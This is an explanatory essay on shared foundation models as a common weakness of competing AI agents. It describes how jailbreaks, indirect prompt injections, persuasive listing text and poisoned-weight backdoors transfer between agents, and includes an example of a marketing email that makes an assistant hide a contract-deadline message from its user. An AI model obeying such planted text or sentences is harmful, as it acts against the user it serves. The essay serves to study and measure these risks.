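# Shared foundation models as a common weakness of competing AI agents

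## What competing agents share, and what it means for an exploit to transfer

An AI agent is a software product in which a language model reads outside material, such as emails, web pages or product listings, and acts on it through tools, for example by sending a message, editing a file or placing an order. Many firms that sell agents rent or download a foundation model instead of training their own. A foundation model is a large model that one developer has trained on broad data and that many products use. Competing agents can therefore run on the same model. An exploit is an input that reliably makes an agent act against its user's interest. It transfers if the same input, unchanged, also works on a competitor's agent.

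Two rival online shops, A and B, each use an agent to buy stock from wholesalers' listings, and both agents run on the same model. A wholesaler adds a sentence to a headphone listing claiming that the product is a best-seller with more than ten thousand customers. Shop A's agent then pays about an eighth more for those headphones than for an otherwise identical pair. Does shop B's agent overpay too?

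The shops are invented, but the size of the effect comes from an experiment in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026). The researchers had language models choose between two products with the same price, rating and specifications. They then added a sentence to one product's description and raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point measures what the sentence is worth to the seller. For the best-seller claim, it was 12.9% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, or roughly $17 on a $130 item. It was 13.4% on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and only 1.8% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. So B would not necessarily be safe with a different model. Even with the same model, the amount B overpaid might change with the wording of its task. Across four wordings with the same meaning, the premiums for strong sentences varied by up to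 8 percentage points.

B overpays only if four conditions hold. Its agent must come across the listing and read the sentence intact. The model must respond to the sentence as it did at A. B's own instructions must not cancel the effect, for instance by telling the agent to choose the cheapest of any equivalent products. Finally, no later check, such as a spending cap or a human buyer who approves orders, may stop the purchase. These conditions depend on different parts of the agent, and rivals share only some of those parts.

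### The layers of an agent

The base weights are the bottom layer. They are the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection, much of it from the internet. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, developers usually train the model further by showing it example answers and then rewarding the outputs that people prefer, partly to curb harmful behaviour. A firm that holds a copy of the weights can train them again for its own purpose. The result is a derivative model, whose weights start out identical to the original's and change to some degree during training.

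The firm builds a scaffold around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls this scaffold a "harness" and includes in it the loop, the tools, the handling of context and the guardrails. The loop turns a chatbot into an agent. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and this repeats until the task is finished. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) separates tools and environment from the harness and argues that behaviour depends on all of them together, so an attack can still succeed against a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Anthropic sells the model and so has some interest in spreading the responsibility, but the spending cap at shop B supports the same conclusion.

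The last layer is the outside material the agents read. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. NIST traces many of the security problems in language model applications to this design, which lets an attacker who controls only a document insert text that works as an instruction.

Competing agents most often share the underlying model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that most firms without their own frontier model build their scaffolds on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The scaffolds vary much more, even within a single product. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, runs only on OpenAI models, but each customer fills in the instruction templates, so the scaffold differs from one customer to the next. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI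 controls both the model and the scaffold. Some agents also share a way of connecting to tools, as 20 of the 30 support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for this purpose.

Competing agents also read the same outside material. When a wholesaler publishes a listing, every buying agent that searches the catalogue reads it. A wholesaler who wants to attack these agents doesn't need to know which ones exist or target them one by one.

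### Three ways to share a model

Two firms may call the same hosted model. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send text and get text back. If both firms use the same version with the same settings, any difference in behaviour must come from the scaffold, the material the agents read, or chance, since models usually pick their words at random from a range of likely ones. An attacker cannot inspect the weights but can pay for access and practise on the same model that the targets use.

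The firms may instead run different derivatives of one open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows which base model the target firm started from and has a complete copy of it. He has never queried the firm's own version and knows nothing about the data the firm trained it on. He can still develop an attack on the base model for as long as he likes, then send it to the derivative. Whether it works there depends on how much the extra training changed the model. Tan and colleagues expect fairly little change, because such training tends to leave a model's internal representations in place.

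Models that different developers trained separately share the least. They have no weights in common, only overlapping training text and similar methods. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that models that represent harmless prompts in similar ways also tend to fall to the same attacks, which is a reason to expect some transfer even between these models. When the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, attacks on the imitator transferred better to the original. A firm that trains on a competitor's outputs may therefore take on some of the competitor's weaknesses without access to its weights.

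### Four kinds of exploit

A jailbreak is a prompt that an attacker enters as the user to get a model to produce what its safety training should prevent, such as instructions for a crime. Much of the laboratory evidence on transfer concerns jailbreaks. It applies to the two shops only by analogy, because a jailbreak has to overcome a trained refusal, and no one trained the buying agent to refuse best-sellers.

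In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read while working, and the user is the victim. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a marketing email causes an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary the user asked for. Whether such an attack transfers to a rival's agent can depend on the scaffold, because an injection that calls for a tool the agent lacks will fail, however similar the models are.

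Persuasive or misleading content makes a product look better than it is, or a competitor's look worse, without telling the model what to choose. *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, a report by The Decoder, describes a classification that makes the same distinction: hidden instructions target what the agent perceives, while slanted or authoritative-sounding text targets how it reasons. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested both kinds of attack in a simulated market, where some restaurants' descriptions contained fake awards, made-up customer numbers or alarming claims about rivals, and others contained text posing as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the attacks, while GPT-4o was vulnerable to both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash largely resisted persuasion but was partly vulnerable to the strongest injection, so a model's resistance to one kind does not reliably predict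 its resistance to the other.

The border is not sharp. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), text planted in search results and product pages steered a shopping agent to an item at $49.99 when one at $13.71 was available. *AgentLAB* classifies this as an injection, though the planted text praises premium quality and gives no instructions. It is also debatable whether the best-seller sentence is an exploit at all, because Buecheler and colleagues stipulate that their claims are true, and ten thousand customers are some evidence of quality. The sentence is worrying because the seller can use it to charge a markup that the buyer never sees.

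An attacker can plant a flaw in a model's weights before any product is built on them, either by placing material on public websites that developers later collect for training (data poisoning) or by publishing a doctored model for others to build on (model poisoning). The attacker often wants a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until a trigger appears. Every product built on those weights, including rivals' products, inherits the flaw unless later training happens to remove it. Separately trained models don't inherit flaws from one another, but they may share one if their developers collected the same poisoned pages.

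### Measuring transfer

Suppose a researcher makes N attacks for a source agent S and sends them unchanged to a target agent T. For attack number i, write sᵢ = 1 if it succeeds on S and 0 if it fails, and tᵢ likewise for T. The attack success rate on the source is the share of attacks that work there:

ASR(S) = Σ sᵢ / N

The transfer rate counts the attacks that work on both, and researchers divide that count by different things. Tan and colleagues divide by all attacks tried. *SEMA* (2026), a work on jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, keeps only the attacks that succeeded on the source:

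Transfer rate over all attacks = Σ sᵢtᵢ / N

Transfer rate over source successes = Σ sᵢtᵢ / Σ sᵢ

The rate over all attacks equals the rate over source successes multiplied by ASR(S). Say the wholesaler tries 200 sentences on shop A's agent and then lists them all where shop B's agent reads them:

| | Works on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on A | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Fails on A | 16 | 144 | 160 |
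| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The transfer rate over all attacks is 12% (24/200), which is the chance that a sentence picked at random from the 200 works on both shops. Among the sentences that worked on A, the rate is 60% (24/40), which is the chance that a seller who tests on A first and uses only what works there will also succeed at the other shop.

The choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the wholesaler writes another 200 sentences for a shop C, whose agent is easily fooled. Of these, 160 work on C, and 48 of those also work on B. C then looks like a more dangerous source than A when transfers are counted as a share of all attacks (24% against 12%), but a less dangerous one when they are counted as a share of the attacks that worked on the source (30% against 60%).

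Neither rate means much unless we know how often the sentences work on B in general. In the table, 60% of the sentences that worked on A also worked on B, compared with 10% of those that failed on A. That gap is the sign of a common weakness. If success on one agent were unrelated to success on the other, we would expect only 8 sentences to work on both, instead of 24.

Published figures differ just as much. Dziemian and colleagues ran an open competition in which participants attacked 13 models. Across all attempts, the success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then sent every model 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one of them, and the rates rose to between 2.5% and 53%. Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most vulnerable. These higher rates combine transfer between models with repeat successes,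 because each model was also sent the attacks that had already worked on it.

Repeated trials matter because many attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model they had already worked on. If an attack works only half the time on its source model, we should expect a success rate of only 50% even on a rival that is an exact copy. Angell and colleagues account for this by sampling ten responses to every prompt and scoring each from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it is. The average score is the jailbreak's strength, and the highest score determines whether it succeeded. They then measure how well strength on the source predicts success on the target by calculating how often a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed on the target.

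Counting an attack as successful if any of several tries works can make a weak attack look strong, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An attack that succeeds with probability p on one try succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. One published comparison they examine allowed 392 tries per request, enough for an attack with p = 1% to succeed at least once 98% of the time. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an older Llama model 50 times each, with the sampling set to be very random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. A transfer test that gives the target many tries therefore needs to try the plain request the same number of times, so that successes due only to repetition aren't counted as transfer. The average success rate matters for harms that add up, such as overpayment,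 while the chance of at least one success matters for harms that need to happen only once, such as leaking a supplier's bank details.

Another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, and its errors also affect the measured success rate. If the judge recognises a fraction TPR of the true successes and wrongly passes a fraction FPR of the failures, the measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true rate is 50% on two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors raise one rate and lower the other. If the two systems were the source and target of an exploit, this difference would look just like partial transfer.

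An exploit's success is easy to judge when it is measured by price, but the threshold for success is a choice. Buecheler and colleagues also tested a sentence that claims an expert recommendation. At equal prices, it won at least three quarters of the choices on all six models that engaged with the task. The price premium it could support ranged from 1.6% on Claude Sonnet, which is highly sensitive to price, to 19.8% on GPT-4o. The sentence therefore transfers to all six models if the seller only wants to be picked, but to only two if the seller also wants to charge 10% more.

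## Theory: why shared components make failures arrive together

Security researchers worried about shared software long before companies sold AI agents. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had itself become a danger. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda could spread quickly between computers because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. Security writers call this state a monoculture, a word borrowed from farming.

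Geer and colleagues' central argument is that a spare computer protects a business against random faults, since two machines rarely break on the same day, but not against an attack on a flaw that both machines have. Only a different kind of computer helps against such an attack, so they wanted no operating system to exceed half of the machines in government or in any critical industry. The trade association that published their report had spent years warning regulators about Microsoft, but the argument about spare computers is valid regardless of its source.

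The argument about spares that share a flaw applies to agents better than the argument about worms does. A worm has to spread from victim to victim, while a doctored product listing can stay in one place and affect the agents that read it. If a buyer consults five shops whose agents run on one model, four of those agents are in effect spares with the same flaw as the first.

The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) explained why customers might choose popular software too often. Such software attracts more attacks, and each customer takes this "monoculture penalty" into account when choosing. But each new customer makes the software a more attractive target for everyone else who uses it, and has no reason to consider that added risk.

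### Firms that gain alone and lose together

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nobody attacks. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm chooses between its own human evaluator and an algorithm from a single vendor. The human evaluators make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

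Suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to whoever hires them. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm can then expect a hire of this value:

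| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.7 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 128.2 | 123.9 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get 123.9 each. They would have got 124.1 each if both had kept their evaluators. Both firms miss the best candidate when the shared ranking puts her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. Two separate evaluators both miss her only 11.6% of the time, although each is worse than the algorithm, because the firm that hires second gets an independent chance to notice her.

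Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though their hires would be better overall if both used human evaluators. The first condition is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about first place, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in that same ranking. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models of error don't. Under one of them, called Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

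The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, and in another case the total fell by about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that firms that choose selfishly still get at least half of the best possible total, however many firms and sources of advice there are.

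That limit can fail under attack because it assumes that, for any two candidates, the advice is more likely to rank them correctly than incorrectly. Without some such assumption, the loss has no bound. An attacker tries to break this assumption for one chosen item. If a seller finds a sentence that makes the more expensive of two identical pairs of headphones come out on top, the AI model now ranks those two products incorrectly more often than correctly. The hiring model also depends on scarcity, since the harm comes from two firms wanting the same person, whereas two shops can both overpay for the same headphones. The incentive still carries over, because each firm can have a good reason to adopt the better model even if a market full of such firms can make more of its mistakes together.

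### Shared components and shared mistakes

The two hiring firms use exactly the same algorithm, but rival agents usually share only some of their parts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore proposed the component-sharing hypothesis: systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model, will fail the same people more often. They measure this with a ratio:

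H = (share of cases in which every system fails) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

If the systems fail independently, H is 1. In the earlier table of 200 sentences from the wholesaler, each shop's agent fell for 20% of the sentences and both fell for the same 12%, so H is 0.12 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 3.

Experiments by Bommasani and colleagues support the hypothesis for shared data but only partly for shared models. They trained small classifiers on credit and census records, some on the same people and others on separate samples from the same population. The classifiers that shared their data generally failed together more often, although their individual error rates were nearly identical. Contrary to the hypothesis, image classifiers built on CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, failed together less often than classifiers trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity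 photographs. The researchers suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of that collection, while CLIP was trained on far more data.

Among the classifiers that shared a foundation model, those that left it unchanged and trained only a small layer on top failed together more than those that retrained all the weights, for both images and text. But a method that left 99.92% of a language model's parameters unchanged produced about as much joint failure as full retraining, so the number of shared parameters is a poor estimate of shared risk. The failures were ordinary mistakes by small classifiers, with no attacker looking for them, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be for exploits.

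In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask what it would take to stop several models trained on one dataset from failing on the same input. They study the probability that all k models get an input wrong, and distinguish two causes of such joint failures.

Sometimes models fail together because their shared training data leaves out a rare group. If the group makes up a fraction p of the population, a sample of n people contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When that happens, all k models are likely to fail on the group, however often the developer reruns the training. With n = 1/p, the sample misses the group a little over a third of the time. Reducing that to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and 0.1% takes about 6.9 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning method avoids this logarithmic increase in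 the data needed.

In other cases the fault lies in the random choices a training program makes, such as its starting values, and running the program again on the same data helps. Suppose a single run errs on the input with probability q, and a fresh dataset changes the answer with probability at most ρ when the random choices are held fixed. Then for most datasets, all k runs err together with probability at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, the probability that three runs all err is at most 0.8% for at least 90% of datasets.

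A shared foundation model behaves more like shared data. Let q_B be the probability that a product built on base model B fails on a given input, and suppose the firms do the rest of their work independently. If they share one base model, all k products fail with probability E[q_Bᵏ], where E is the average over the base models they might have used. If each firm has its own, the probability is (E[q_B])ᵏ, which is never larger. For example, if nine in ten base models have q_B = 1% and the tenth has 41%, the average is 5%. Three firms' products then all fail 0.0125% of the time with separate base models and 0.69% of the time with a shared one, about 55 times as often. Cohen and colleagues add that repeating only the later training cannot generally remove a blind spot that comes from the base model.

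### How many firms fall at once

The same reasoning gives the spread of damage across a whole market. Let Xᵢ be 1 if an exploit compromises firm i and 0 if it doesn't. Every firm has the same probability p of falling, and every pair of firms has the same correlation r. Each Xᵢ then has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r × p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so for the number of compromised firms X:

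Var(X) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With 100 firms and p = 5%, an average of 5 firms are compromised whatever r is. If firms are compromised independently, the standard deviation is √4.75, or about 2.2. At r = 0.5, the bracketed term equals 50.5 and the standard deviation rises to about 15.5. In the wholesaler example, r = (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5. In the example with ten base models, r is about 0.3.

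One simple way to get r = 0.5 is to assume that half of all exploits target something in the shared model, so each works on every firm or on none. The other half target something that differs between firms, so they succeed or fail independently at each firm. An exploit then has a 2.5% chance of compromising all 100 firms. If the firms had nothing in common, the chance of compromising at least 20 would be about one in ten million. Other patterns can produce the same r with a different chance of total failure, because the formula determines only the spread.

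Adding firms shrinks the standard deviation of the compromised share towards zero if the firms are independent, but at r = 0.5 it never falls below about 15% of the market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models how much capital a company would need to hold against its agents' mistakes. A single agent would require $2,245. With 256 independent agents, the requirement falls to $153 per agent because their losses rarely coincide. If all 256 share a base model, it is $782 per agent.

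Testing agents one at a time measures p but not r. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) criticises current robustness tests for this reason, because a set of models with identical flaws can get the same scores as a set with different ones. Buying from different developers does not guarantee that r is zero. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of trading agents, cites a measurement across more than 350 language models that found about 60% agreement on incorrect answers.

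### What an exploit earns

So far p has stayed fixed, as if attackers took no notice of who shares a model. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe an attacker who wants money, and who values an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. For N firms, a transfer rate τ, a gain g per compromised firm and a development cost C, an exploit pays when

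C < N × τ × g

Here τ is the rate over source successes, since an attacker can test an exploit before releasing it.

Suppose there are 100 firms and each compromised agent is worth $500 to an attacker. An attacker earns $5,000 from an exploit with a transfer rate of 10%, and $30,000 from one with a rate of 60%. Suppose also that the costs of building the possible exploits are spread evenly between $0 and $50,000. At a 10% transfer rate, attackers build the cheapest 10% of exploits and each hits 10 firms, an average of one compromised firm per possible exploit. At 60%, they build the cheapest 60% and each hits 60 firms, an average of 36. A sixfold increase in the transfer rate therefore increases average damage 36-fold, so sharing raises the mean damage as well as its spread.

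Real attackers seem to respond to development costs in this way. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) predicted that mass attackers would keep using an old exploit until it stopped being profitable, and confirmed this on two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec. They also cite earlier work in which web attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities. Attackers are also deterred by work they must repeat for every victim. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is his dog's name. Learning the name might open his account, but finding the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than they are worth. An attacker whose targets share a model can avoid that kind of repeated work.

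But the 36-fold figure depends on exploits being expensive. The wholesaler's best-seller sentence costs almost nothing to write, and he would list it even if few agents fell for it. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make exploits cheaper in general, so that attackers can afford to target products with few users. If every cost in the example fell twentyfold, all the exploits would pay even at a transfer rate of 10%, and the shared market would suffer 6 times as much damage as the diverse one, not 36. Variety would deter attackers much less, but it would still limit how many firms each exploit reached.

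### When sharing is safer

Bruce Schneier, who helped write the 2003 report, later had doubts about it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it might have reached, because machines with the same operating system still had different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs. He also thought one system locked down by experts was far safer than two run by less skilled people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) is sceptical too, and warns against judging algorithms by a quick comparison with crops.

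*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, a 2008 workshop report by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, helps settle which side is right about defence. The workshop's experts approved of the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers, because many break-ins exploit badly configured machines, and one carefully built configuration has fewer such mistakes than thousands of improvised ones. But they warned that uniform machines are more exposed to attacks on flaws in the software itself. To counter those attacks, they recommended artificial diversity, which randomly changes each copy's internal layout so that many attacks crash but the software still behaves normally in ordinary use.

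Competing agents benefit less from sharing than the Air Force did, because they share the model's flaws while each firm can still make its own mistakes in its scaffold. The differences between scaffolds may, however, block an exploit at some firms, as happened with the Storm worm. The case for sharing is strongest when the developer defends the model better than the firms could defend models of their own, and the firms also use a scaffold that experts have secured.

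Repair is the other great advantage of sharing. In the model of Allodi and colleagues, the number of systems still vulnerable after time t is N × θ × e^(−λt), where N is the number of systems, θ is the fraction that has the flaw at the start, and λ is the rate at which owners install the patch. They cite a study in which patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months, which corresponds to a half-life of nearly two months or longer. Geer and colleagues note that the patch was already six months old when Slammer struck. With a hosted model, the developer can fix the one copy that everyone uses, and the number of vulnerable firms could drop to zero in a day. Firms that run their own derivatives, like Windows users, each have a separate copy to fix. In theory, one repair can protect everyone if there is one copy, the flaw is in the model, and someone notices it, but how well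 developers repair such flaws in practice is an empirical question.

Errors may be harder to notice when agents share a model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes five fraud-detection agents that share an architecture and proposes testing them all on the same new kinds of fraud. If every agent confidently passes a fraudulent payment, there is no disagreement that might prompt a second look. Agents built on different models would at least sometimes disagree.

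A shared model could also be better than the separate ones. The table compares 100 firms on separate models with 100 firms on an equally weak shared model and 100 firms on a stronger one. The rows for shared models use the pattern described earlier, in which half of the exploits work on either all firms or none.

| | Average firms compromised | Standard deviation | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 20 |
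|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, p = 5%, r = 0 | 5 | 2.2 | 99.4% | 0.00001% |
| Shared model, p = 5%, r = 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 | 52.2% | 2.5% |
| Stronger shared model, p = 2%, r = 0.5 | 2 | 9.9 | 44.4% | 1% |

If every firm loses the same amount and the losses add up, the stronger shared model is better, with 2 compromised firms on average instead of 5. If a single breach does all the harm, for instance because all 100 shops hold the same supplier's bank details, a shared model is better even if it is no stronger than the others. An attacker then needs only one weak shop, and with 100 different models will almost certainly find one. Schneier makes a similar point about a company's network, which an attacker can enter through any of its different components.

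Separate models are better when harm grows faster than the number of victims, as it might if customers could switch to another shop after 5 failures but had nowhere to go after 100. If harm grows with the square of the number of compromised firms, the stronger shared model causes about three and a half times as much expected harm as the separate ones, even though it compromises fewer firms on average. To match them at r = 0.5, it would have to cut each firm's risk from 5% to about 0.6%. Cohen and colleagues find a related advantage for weaker but independent models: two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can fail together less often than one model trained on all of it and used twice.

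## How many competing products run on the same models

How often an exploit hits rivals together depends on how many of them share a model, and companies seldom publish that. The closest to a full count is the index of 30 agents by Staufer and colleagues, who report in their summary that nearly all of them use GPT, Claude or Gemini. But they also note that Chinese developers run their own models, and five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, so the true share may be closer to five in six. Nine of the 30 let customers choose among model providers, so knowing the product isn't always enough to know the model.

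The index covers prominent general-purpose products as they stood on 31 December 2025. It leaves out agents built for one field, such as legal analysis, and tools that companies keep for internal use, such as a buying agent that a shop has built for itself.

### Rivals known to share a model

The clearest cases come from coding agents. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that now goes by the name Grok Build, competes directly with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. A programmer using a Claude model in Cursor and another using Anthropic's Claude Code may be running the same weights in different scaffolds. HubSpot's Breeze is in a similar position because it depends on OpenAI's models and the index lists it in the same category as AgentKit, OpenAI's tool for building agents.

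Cursor also shares an open-weight model family with Cognition, another seller of coding agents. Cursor says that it built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cognition announced that it built SWE-1.7 on Kimi K2.7. An attacker who practises on K2.5 is therefore using the exact model that Cursor started from, but only a related version of the one that Cognition started from.

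Such overlaps can change within months. Cognition launched SWE-1.7 on 8 July 2026, according to *SWE-1 Models by Cognition* (2026), a page in the third-party directory LLM Reference. The directory's *SWE-2 Models by Cognition* (2026) dates the successor to SWE-1.7, which starts from Kimi K3, to 10 September. Cursor is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, so that model would have no Kimi base.

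Cursor and Cognition have not always disclosed their base models. In *Introducing SWE-1.5* (October 2025), the programmer Simon Willison noted that Cursor and Windsurf, the editor that carries Cognition's models, both seemed unwilling to name the bases of their new coding models. Cognition used the undisclosed base of SWE-1.5 again for a preview of SWE-1.6 (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, *Introducing SWE 1.6*, 2026). Cursor left Kimi out of its announcement of Composer 2 in March 2026 and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot then congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

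Companies that share a base model can still do a great deal of their own training. A Cursor executive told users that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the rest of the training. Cursor trained the weights further on a large collection of code, then rewarded good results in a simulated version of its own agent. Cognition reported that K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns, and said it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically on trustworthiness. Further training may therefore remove known flaws in the base but leave unknown ones in the product. Only transfer experiments can show how often such flaws survive.

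### Counting the descendants of open-weight models

Most figures on derivatives come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish model weights. Someone who uploads a modified model can tag its parent, and researchers assemble family trees from the tags. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg did this for a snapshot of 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants across five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were compressed copies (quantizations) and five were versions with further training.

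Alibaba's Qwen has by far the most derivatives, but estimates of the number vary. Alibaba, which has an obvious interest in a high count, claims more than 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448, about half as many, against 82,506 for Google and roughly 58,000 for Meta. Different definitions may explain the gap. In a March 2026 survey of its own site, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included.

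Hugging Face's own figures are inconsistent. *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives the same 113,000 Qwen derivatives for mid-2025. But the August report says Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, which implies a total of about 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of that year. Mid-2025 is therefore probably too early for that total.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count. It includes only derivatives with more than five downloads, made from about 1,500 leading language models, and excludes copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the same group, reports that more organisations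 released open models in 2025, yet new fine-tuned models became more concentrated on five suppliers.

These counts are weak evidence of how many competing products share a model. Cursor sells Composer only through its own software, so commercial derivatives like it don't appear in the tree. Many of the uploads that do appear come from hobbyists, and FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct children in Laufer and colleagues' data. Each family also contains many models. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so the 151,448 derivatives average about 330 per model, though they are surely spread very unevenly.

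Downloads are an even weaker guide to what firms deploy. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from that copy, while an automated test may download the same file every day. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) describe how automated tests for a popular model-running program download a small, old Meta model that hardly anyone uses. They therefore count only one download per user per day and exclude models more than a year old from some analyses.

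According to Hugging Face's March survey, the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues report the same percentage for the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. If the survey took its figure from their work, it considerably overstates how concentrated downloads are.

### What request traffic adds

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to hundreds of different models, so its records show which models those customers use. It measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed these records up to November 2025. Proprietary models from outside China handled 70% of the tokens on average, and open-weight models had reached about a third by the end of that period. No open model steadily held more than 20 to 25% of the open-weight traffic, or at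 most about 8% of the total.

The leading developer of open models differs depending on whether one measures traffic or the number of derivative models. DeepSeek's open models handled 14.4 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, against 5.6 trillion for Qwen. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of open-model traffic fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although developers were still basing about a tenth of new derivatives on its models. The zero is partly due to limited data, since OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most used open models each month.

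It is unclear how well OpenRouter represents the wider market. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, call its traffic representative. Longpre and colleagues considered using its data but decided against it, because its users are a limited group and its figures are skewed toward models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. They consider cleaned Hugging Face downloads far more reliable, though four of them work for Hugging Face. Their objection still seems right here, because purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in OpenRouter's data, and large sellers of agents have good reason to buy directly.

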